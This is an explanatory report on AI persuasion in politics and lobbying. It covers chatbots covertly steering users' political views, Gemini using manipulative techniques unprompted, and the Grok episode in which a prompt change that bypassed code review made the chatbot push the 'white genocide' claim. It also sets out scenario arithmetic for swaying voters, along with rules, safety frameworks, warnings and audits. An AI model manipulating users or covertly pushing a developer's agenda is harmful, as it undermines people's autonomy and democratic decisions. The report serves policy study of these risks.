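None of these accounts describes a developer using chatbots to persuade voters one at a time, or using AI to predict how lawmakers would react. Build American AI gathered most of its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters with ordinary online advertisements, for about $1 per name, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Evidence of developers using AI for persuasion or prediction could still emerge later. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* notes that the Trump campaign's use of Cambridge Analytica came to light only after the 2016 election, and suggests that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms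 may not be known until 2027 or later.

### Choosing what a model will argue for

Developers already decide which arguments their models will make. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, and Microsoft's Copilot won't criticise politicians. A developer could use the same power to protect its own business. For example, its chatbot could write persuasive letters against a tax on data centres but give only a balanced summary when asked to support the tax. Whether any developer has done this is conjecture.

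It can be hard to tell why a model's politics have changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two versions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The version tested in July 2026 was more willing than the one tested in February to answer conservatives' questions about abortion, and the content of its answers had changed too. Outsiders can't see whether xAI intended these changes or they were a side effect of other training decisions.

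The change also disappeared from the average when the audit counted refusals as neutral, with a score of 5. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gives strongly one-sided answers, scored 9, to the rest. Its average is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4,

which looks almost neutral, although everyone who got an answer got a one-sided one.

Grok was also the only chatbot in the audit whose answers about gun control matched the identity users expressed in a conversation about abortion. A chatbot that tells people on each side what they want to hear might harden their opinions, but it wouldn't move them all towards the developer's position.

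### The Grok episode of May 2025

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour much faster by editing its system prompt. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide, in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Users noticed because the replies were public and plainly out of place.

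xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had circumvented the company's code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, change its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as a news agency report on SpaceDaily explains.

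Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. This is weak evidence that they did, because chatbots often invent explanations for their own behaviour. Musk had previously accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", but this doesn't show that he was involved in the change.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025). In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after another change to its prompt, and xAI removed the instruction, as NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

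The May episode shows that one person with the right access can change what a chatbot tells the public within hours. It doesn't show that such changes persuade people, and this one was so clumsy that it probably persuaded few. An instruction that affected only answers about a particular tax bill would have been much harder to notice. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested one method for detecting ideological steering, using Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten for the test to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method appeared to work, but this was a single comparison with a deliberately strong bias.

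### Can a biased assistant change views without being told to persuade?

A developer might be able to influence people without telling its chatbot to persuade them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk freely with a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants didn't know it might be biased. In one task, they acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services, then discussed their plan with the chatbot and could revise it.

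| Service | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The table shows the average change in each service's share of the money, in percentage points. Both groups moved towards the chatbot's politics and away from their own party's. In this task, 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion. The other task covered obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most participants began that task by asking what the subject was, and a biased chatbot still usually shifted their views.

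People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. But Fisher and colleagues had also given the model explicit instructions for particular topics, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a general political lean from the effect of an instruction to argue.

Writing assistants provide a clearer test because they only suggest words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

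*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found the same pattern in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The effect isn't limited to subjects people have barely considered, since the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift, the study's lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

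These results seem to conflict with the field experiment in which eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income barely changed anyone's view. The most likely reason is that the writing studies focused people's attention on the issue. Everyone had to write an argument about it and was asked for their opinion soon afterwards, while an ordinary user might go months without writing about an issue like the death penalty.

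A writing assistant could also mislead officials about public opinion without changing it. In five studies with 2,939 writers, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examined how AI help with political paragraphs distorts the opinions readers attribute to writers. The researchers also trained models to make the AI's suggestions less distorting. A developer could presumably train them to increase distortion instead, making thousands of sincere letters about a bill sound slightly more favourable than their senders were.

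### Unreleased models and private conversations

Every developer can use a new model before its customers can, but it is uncertain how much this would help its lobbying. The best available clue is that OpenAI's GPT-4o became 3.5 points more persuasive in the seven months between two versions. A developer with a similar head start might win over slightly more of the people it talks to. It would still have to get people to talk to it, and an official's advisers could check its claims.

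A company might extend its lead by training its models to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful organisations with privileged access to this kind of post-training could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. But the large gains in their experiments were on small open models, which other organisations can also train.

A developer could study users' conversations in bulk to learn, for example, which worries about data centres come up most often and which answers end the discussion. That would be a form of human modelling, and Anthropic's published analysis of 250,000 conversations shows that a developer can at least sort them by political topic. A developer could also use what one person has said to persuade that person. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) warns that combining private preferences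 and behavioural data with persuasive text could create tools for mass manipulation, and that giving platform owners these tools would endanger democracy.

The evidence so far is that personal details add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, though concern about their use is reasonable. Ordinary conversations also don't record people's opinions before and after, so a developer with a billion conversations might know what people asked but not whether anyone changed their mind. It could survey its users to find out, but repeatedly asking them what they thought of AI regulation would attract attention.

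### Does persuasive AI concentrate power?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue in their 2026 study that AI that can out-persuade experts could concentrate power in two ways. If access is unequal, rich companies, campaigns and governments could use the best systems to widen their lead. If access is equal, the developers could still gain, because they decide which positions the models will argue for. The second risk is more troubling for regulators, because giving both sides of a dispute the same chatbot wouldn't remove it.

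How much power this gives a developer depends on how many people its chatbot reaches. Imagine a state with 10 million voters and a ballot measure on data centres. Suppose 30% of voters use one company's chatbot, 5% of those users have a full conversation about the measure, and the chatbot argues against it with the 12.9-point immediate effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Average opinion in the state moves by

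0.30 × 0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.19 points.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Scenario | Voters who use the chatbot | Users exposed | Effect on them (points) | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 5% | 12.9 | 0.19 |
| Twice as many users | 60% | 5% | 12.9 | 0.39 |
| Half of users exposed | 30% | 50% | 12.9 | 1.94 |
| Better, unreleased model | 30% | 5% | 16.4 | 0.25 |
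| Vote about ten months later | 30% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Passing remarks, as in the field experiment | 30% | 51% | 2.5 | 0.38 |

If each point is worth one vote in a hundred, which is only a guess, the starting case would switch about 19,000 votes. That would reverse the result only if the margin was below roughly 0.4 percentage points.

Exposure matters most because it could plausibly be 0.5% or 50%, a hundredfold difference, while a better model adds only about a quarter to the result. It is also where a developer has its biggest advantage over an outside group. In the starting case, 150,000 people have the conversation. Chen and colleagues got a 0.88% response rate from Meta users with a $1 payment. At that rate, an outside group would have to show its invitation to about 17 million people, far more than the state has voters. By contrast, people already use the developer's AI, and some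 of them bring up the subject themselves. The New Republic, for example, describes a Californian who uploaded his ballot to Claude and finished choosing in half an hour.

#### Competition

The example assumes that nobody argues for the other side. If a rival chatbot with as many users argued equally well for the measure, the two effects would roughly cancel out. The midterms suggest that developers won't always want the same thing, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic financed opposing networks. If a campaign couldn't get one model to argue its case, it could also switch to another or train an open model itself.

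Competition among AI developers protects campaigns better than it protects voters. If an assistant refuses to help a campaign, the campaign will notice and can try a rival, but a voter who asks a single assistant about a ballot measure has no reason to compare its answer with another's. Competition also offers little protection if all the developers share an interest, as they might on a tax on computing power.

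#### Detection and loss of users

To reach half its users, a developer would have to bring up the measure with people who hadn't asked about it, which is the kind of behaviour that exposed Grok within hours. Biasing only the answers to people who ask would be safer but would reach fewer voters. A company that wants to remain undetected therefore probably couldn't achieve the 1.94 points in the table.

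Detection matters only if it harms the company, for example by making its chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception discussed it with ChatGPT, which was instructed to correct it truthfully. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This made the chatbot 28% less persuasive (confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

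The warning also reduced people's willingness to use AI this way again by 0.20 standard deviations and their support for politicians who use AI to research policy by 0.24. A reputation for bias would therefore reduce a developer's influence over voters and officials. But nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained after an explicit accusation, and people's stated willingness to use a product poorly predicts whether they will give it up. In the field experiment, people rated the covertly persuasive chatbot slightly worse but didn't detectably use it less.

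Such warnings can also hurt honest developers. ChatGPT was arguing for what most economists believe, yet the warning still made it less persuasive. A politician who dislikes a chatbot's accurate answers could get the same result by calling it biased.

#### Cheap access for small groups

Persuasive AI might instead spread power more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if it became cheap, small charities and grassroots activists could compete with better-funded rivals. A 2023 post on Schneier on Security expressed the same hope but predicted that the biggest institutions would benefit most, because lobbying also takes money and insiders.

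The costs that Chen and colleagues measured support the more pessimistic view, at least for persuading voters. Nearly all the money was spent on finding people willing to talk, so free AI would cut a tenants' group's costs by little more than 1%, and a property company could still afford far more conversations than the group could. Small groups have more to gain from AI in research and drafting, where the main expense is staff time rather than reaching the public.

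## Which rules and safeguards exist, and do they work?

Most rules that apply to AI persuasion target deception, such as manipulation by chatbots, hidden sponsorship or the use of invented members of the public. But the experiments suggest that AI persuades mainly by giving people a lot of information quickly, which is usually legal and often welcome. A rule against deception can therefore work as intended and still leave most AI persuasion unaffected.

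### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, in the wording that Inside Privacy quotes. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the guidelines divide each ban into conditions, and that a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them. For political persuasion, the main ones are:

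1. The system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. That matters because models such as Google's Gemini sometimes use manipulative techniques without being asked to.

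Suppose a landlords' association runs a chatbot that falsely tells tenants a rent cap would allow the city to evict them. This is deceptive and might change votes. But a regulator would have to show that voting against the cap was likely to cause significant harm, and the two sides disagree about whether the cap would help tenants. A chatbot that gave the same tenants twenty accurate facts, all against the cap, might not even count as deceptive.

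The ban also targets manipulation, which seems to add little in political debates. On some measures, manipulation helped Gemini more with investments and food supplements, where harm is also easier to prove. The ban may therefore protect consumers better than it protects voters. The Commission's initial plan to amend the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change the prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

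### Who is behind the message?

The AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI system. This prevents one kind of deception, but probably does little to reduce persuasion. Participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew that an AI system would try to persuade them, and they still moved towards the candidate it supported. Voters who know they are talking to a machine may also still not know who is paying for it.

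Since October 2025, the EU's regulation on political advertising has required political advertisements to carry a label that identifies who paid for them. It covers messages designed to influence elections, laws or regulations, so it applies to many lobbying campaigns. It also restricts the use of personal data to target advertisements online. This protects people's privacy, but targeting is one of the weaker ways to make AI persuasive. It is less clear how the regulation applies when a voter starts a conversation with a chatbot than when a campaign buys an advertisement.

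In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to report their clients, the issues they worked on, the bodies they contacted and the money involved. A report might show that a drug company lobbied the Senate about price controls, but it wouldn't show that its lobbyist had rehearsed the meeting with a digital twin of a senator. A rule on disclosing such models would be hard to draft, because a twin may consist of a prompt and a folder of speeches. Experienced lobbyists know much the same information, and nobody would expect them to declare it.

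Some American states have rules on AI in political messages. As passed in 2018, California's bot law forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote or make a sale. It doesn't cover a chatbot that asks residents to write to a county commissioner, because the request concerns neither a vote nor a sale. Other state laws concern fabricated images and recordings of candidates. Such fakes are a real problem, but the text chatbots in the persuasion experiments were effective without them.

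### Checking who sent a comment

Identity checks address the fake and unauthorised comments that turned up in California, New Mexico and Ohio. Large comment campaigns were growing before language models became common. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted the published comments on proposed rules at regulations.gov, which many US federal agencies use. The average rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, and a small number of proposals attracted very large responses. Until recently, people could also inflate the site's count of submitted comments to any number.

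The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, is studying the problem. It began looking for consultants in April 2026 and aims to produce a formal recommendation, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October it asked the public for information on how agencies process comments. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would set rules for verifying electronic submissions and for handling mass and computer-generated comments. Its sponsors described mass comments as a vital part of the process and said the bill should not discourage them.

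Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 2,000 are fake. It introduces an identity check that stops 90% of the fakes but also puts off 10% of the genuine senders. It now receives 200 fake comments and 7,200 genuine ones, so the fake share falls from 20% to

200 ÷ 7,400 ≈ 2.7%.

It also loses 800 real people. If most of them have poor internet access or fear their boss will see their names, the remaining comments could be more authentic but less representative.

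Such an identity check would probably have stopped the 22 New Mexico comments sent in the names of officials and organisations. It wouldn't have affected the campaign for Flock's cameras in Tennessee, where real residents could send AI-drafted emails. Identity checks catch impersonation, but they can't show whether a campaign was spontaneous or how many people share its view.

Another approach is to stop treating comments as votes. American law already supports this approach for federal rules. Marcum and Paine note that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) adds that agencies must respond to the substance of a comment whoever sent it, though it still sees value in separating computer-generated comments from human-written ones. An agency must therefore address a real error that a language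 model finds in a pollution estimate, but it needs to answer ten thousand copies of the same complaint only once.

AI could lead agencies to count comments for and against a rule again. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule. If officials see a chart showing 80% opposition, fake comments could influence them even though the law doesn't require them to consider the totals. Elected bodies have even more reason to look at the totals. Members of the air quality board in Los Angeles, for example, were free to consider how many emails they had received.

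### What the developers promise

In its first safety framework, in 2023, OpenAI tracked four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria a risk must now meet for OpenAI to track it: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

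In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said it ignored the danger to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk less priority just as their systems approached it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a research subject under the framework.

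An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, defended the decision. He thought persuasion was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon, so handling it through the terms of service seemed reasonable to him.

The point about ambiguity is good, because the same ability can debunk a conspiracy theory or promote it. The point about testing is weaker, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the persuasiveness of 19 models, and a company could run a similar experiment on a new model within weeks. OpenAI could make a better case that the risk isn't severe, since the effects fade and most people never have the conversations that produce them. But that would be a reason to set a high threshold and keep measuring, because a company that doesn't measure persuasion won't know when that case no longer holds.

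Restrictions on use also depend on the company noticing violations. Every chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025, including OpenAI's, argued as instructed. Monitoring might detect a network of thousands of fake accounts, but a request for the best arguments to use in a meeting with a minister looks much like ordinary office work.

#### The European code brings manipulation back

OpenAI has since addressed the subject in another document, partly because of European law. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow the EU's code of practice to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the code had made tests for disinformation voluntary, Goldman and Kahn report. Under the final code, developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at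 Georgetown University.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Such decision-makers presumably include ministers and heads of regulators, so the code covers the targets that persuasion research has mostly left out. It also requires developers to test a model at least as hard as a likely misuser would. For persuasion, that should mean testing the model with extra training and instructions to persuade, as well as with its ordinary settings.

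The code places duties on developers and none on the lobbyists who use their models. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. A campaign that trained a small open model to persuade would probably not be covered.

Developers also still have to work out what to test. A taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Testing persuasion on ministers would be especially hard because few will volunteer to take part.

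OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the European code and a California law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release is a better safeguard than testing before release. The framework's definition of manipulation includes influence operations and election interference but, unlike the code's, does not mention decision-makers.

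#### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind did the opposite of OpenAI in 2025 and added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported in September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and is likely to cause severe harm as a result.

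The company also calls this threshold exploratory and gives no number for it. Google DeepMind therefore decides whether, for example, a large shift in opinion that mostly fades within ten months counts as substantial. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

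Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches the threshold, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. The small effects in everyday life support this reasoning, but it is less convincing just before a vote, when many people consult chatbots and nobody has time to correct a misleading answer.

Google DeepMind's framework offers little protection against the developer itself. For misuse risks such as manipulation, the company requires safeguards on how people use a model only when it releases the model externally. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to prevent misuse by insiders. But the Grok episode at xAI showed how quickly someone with the right access can change what a chatbot tells the public. Google DeepMind may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if similar models with weak safeguards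 are already available, so one careless company could lower the standard for others.

Google DeepMind's testing goes further than OpenAI's published plans. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how the company based its tests of Gemini 3 Pro on its experiments with people, and released the materials so that others could repeat the experiments. Success in manipulating people on one topic did not predict success on another, so a model that fails to manipulate people about food supplements could still succeed on taxes.

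Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models in the 2024 version of its safety policy, but considered the ability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Its usage policy once banned all lobbying and campaign content. In August 2025 the company announced narrower restrictions, aimed at deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting. Users had told the company that the broad ban also hindered policy research and civic education.

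### Warning the audience

Short warnings are the safeguard with the best evidence of reducing AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand showed some participants a four-sentence warning before a conversation. It explained that language models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

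In the first study, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people, and the warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with each of 1,216 people, and the warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points, though that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. Also telling some of them which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. Across both studies and both kinds of warning, persuasion fell by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%).

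That percentage may be less certain than it looks. Averaged in points, the reduction was 2.1, while people without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and

2.1 ÷ 8.4 = 25%.

The averages weight the issues differently, so the estimate depends on how the researchers combine the results, and 48% isn't necessarily wrong. A warning clearly helps, but "between a quarter and a half" may be a safer summary.

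A longer lesson can also work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training, and AI was then less likely to persuade them. They scored higher on AI literacy afterwards, but neither their literacy scores nor their trust in AI predicted whether they were persuaded. The lesson worked for some other reason, so it is hard to know which parts a school should copy.

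Warnings have done less in other settings. Warning pop-ups did not remove the advantage of advertisements matched to personality, and telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its influence. Researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Warnings may do more in conversations because people can argue back, which they can't do with an advertisement or an autocomplete suggestion. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, those given the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they had stopped paying attention.

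The content of the warning also matters. A message that AI companies try to correct bias in their models weakened persuasion less than a claim that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. That claim reduced persuasion by 23% even without the picture of OpenAI's chief executive. The version with the picture also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally. Orchinik and Rand's neutral warning had no detectable effect on trust, so it seems the better template for a public notice.

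Orchinik and Rand's participants saw the warning just before the conversation, but a campaign has no reason to show it then. A platform or regulator could require it, but people who see the same four-sentence warning every day may stop reading it, as they do with cookie notices.

### Auditing chatbots from outside

Warnings depend on people resisting in the moment, whereas an audit looks for bias in a chatbot's answers. With the repeated questions that Velez and colleagues proposed, an auditor might ask a chatbot whether to support a ballot measure and record how often the answer favours it. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d from an even split, the auditor needs roughly

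n = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²

answers before the change and the same number after it. That is 400 each time for a shift from 50% to 60%, and 10,000 for a shift from 50% to 52%. A program can easily collect 400 answers, so audits should be good at finding crude bias that affects everyone.

Selective bias is harder to find because the auditor has to imitate the users whom the chatbot targets. Testing 50 issues with ten types of user would take 200,000 answers, and the imitated users might still lack the months of stored conversations that real users have.

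Governments can use their purchasing power to encourage testing. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 Reuters report that the United States would require companies selling AI to the federal government to measure the AI's political bias. The sellers would do the measuring themselves, so it wouldn't be an independent audit. An audit of the AI's answers also can't show how much they persuade people. Measuring that requires an experiment with human participants. Google DeepMind's released materials could help outsiders run one, if they can pay for enough participants.

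### The case against strict rules

In the United States, the First Amendment limits how far laws can regulate political persuasion. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A rule requiring every AI-assisted political message to name its author could face a similar challenge. California passed a law against deceptive AI-altered election content in 2024, and a federal judge blocked most of it within weeks.

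The same amendment protects the right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railway companies had secretly run a publicity campaign against truckers and made it look like the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that this attempt to influence legislation did not break antitrust law, even though it was deceptive. The decision doesn't make astroturfing legal under other laws, and the Court has accepted some disclosure rules for lobbyists. Still, the case shows how reluctant American judges have been to punish people for how they campaign for a law.

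A ban on AI-written letters to officials would stop some astroturfing, but it would also apply to a tenant who speaks little English and uses a chatbot to describe the damp in her flat. A large company would pay people to write its letters instead.

Strict rules could also prevent useful persuasion. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and a health service might use one to encourage vaccination. A safeguard that weakens all persuasion equally isn't neutral. Suppose nine in ten persuasive conversations move people 10 points towards the truth and one in ten moves them 10 points away from it. The average gain is

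0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points,

and a warning that halves every effect reduces it to 4. The same warning would be beneficial if most of the conversations were misleading. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether theirs weakens accurate health advice as much as political argument, and they recommend research on how to make people more discerning instead of generally more sceptical. Until that research exists, there is a better case for putting the warning on a lobbying group's chatbot than on a vaccination clinic's.
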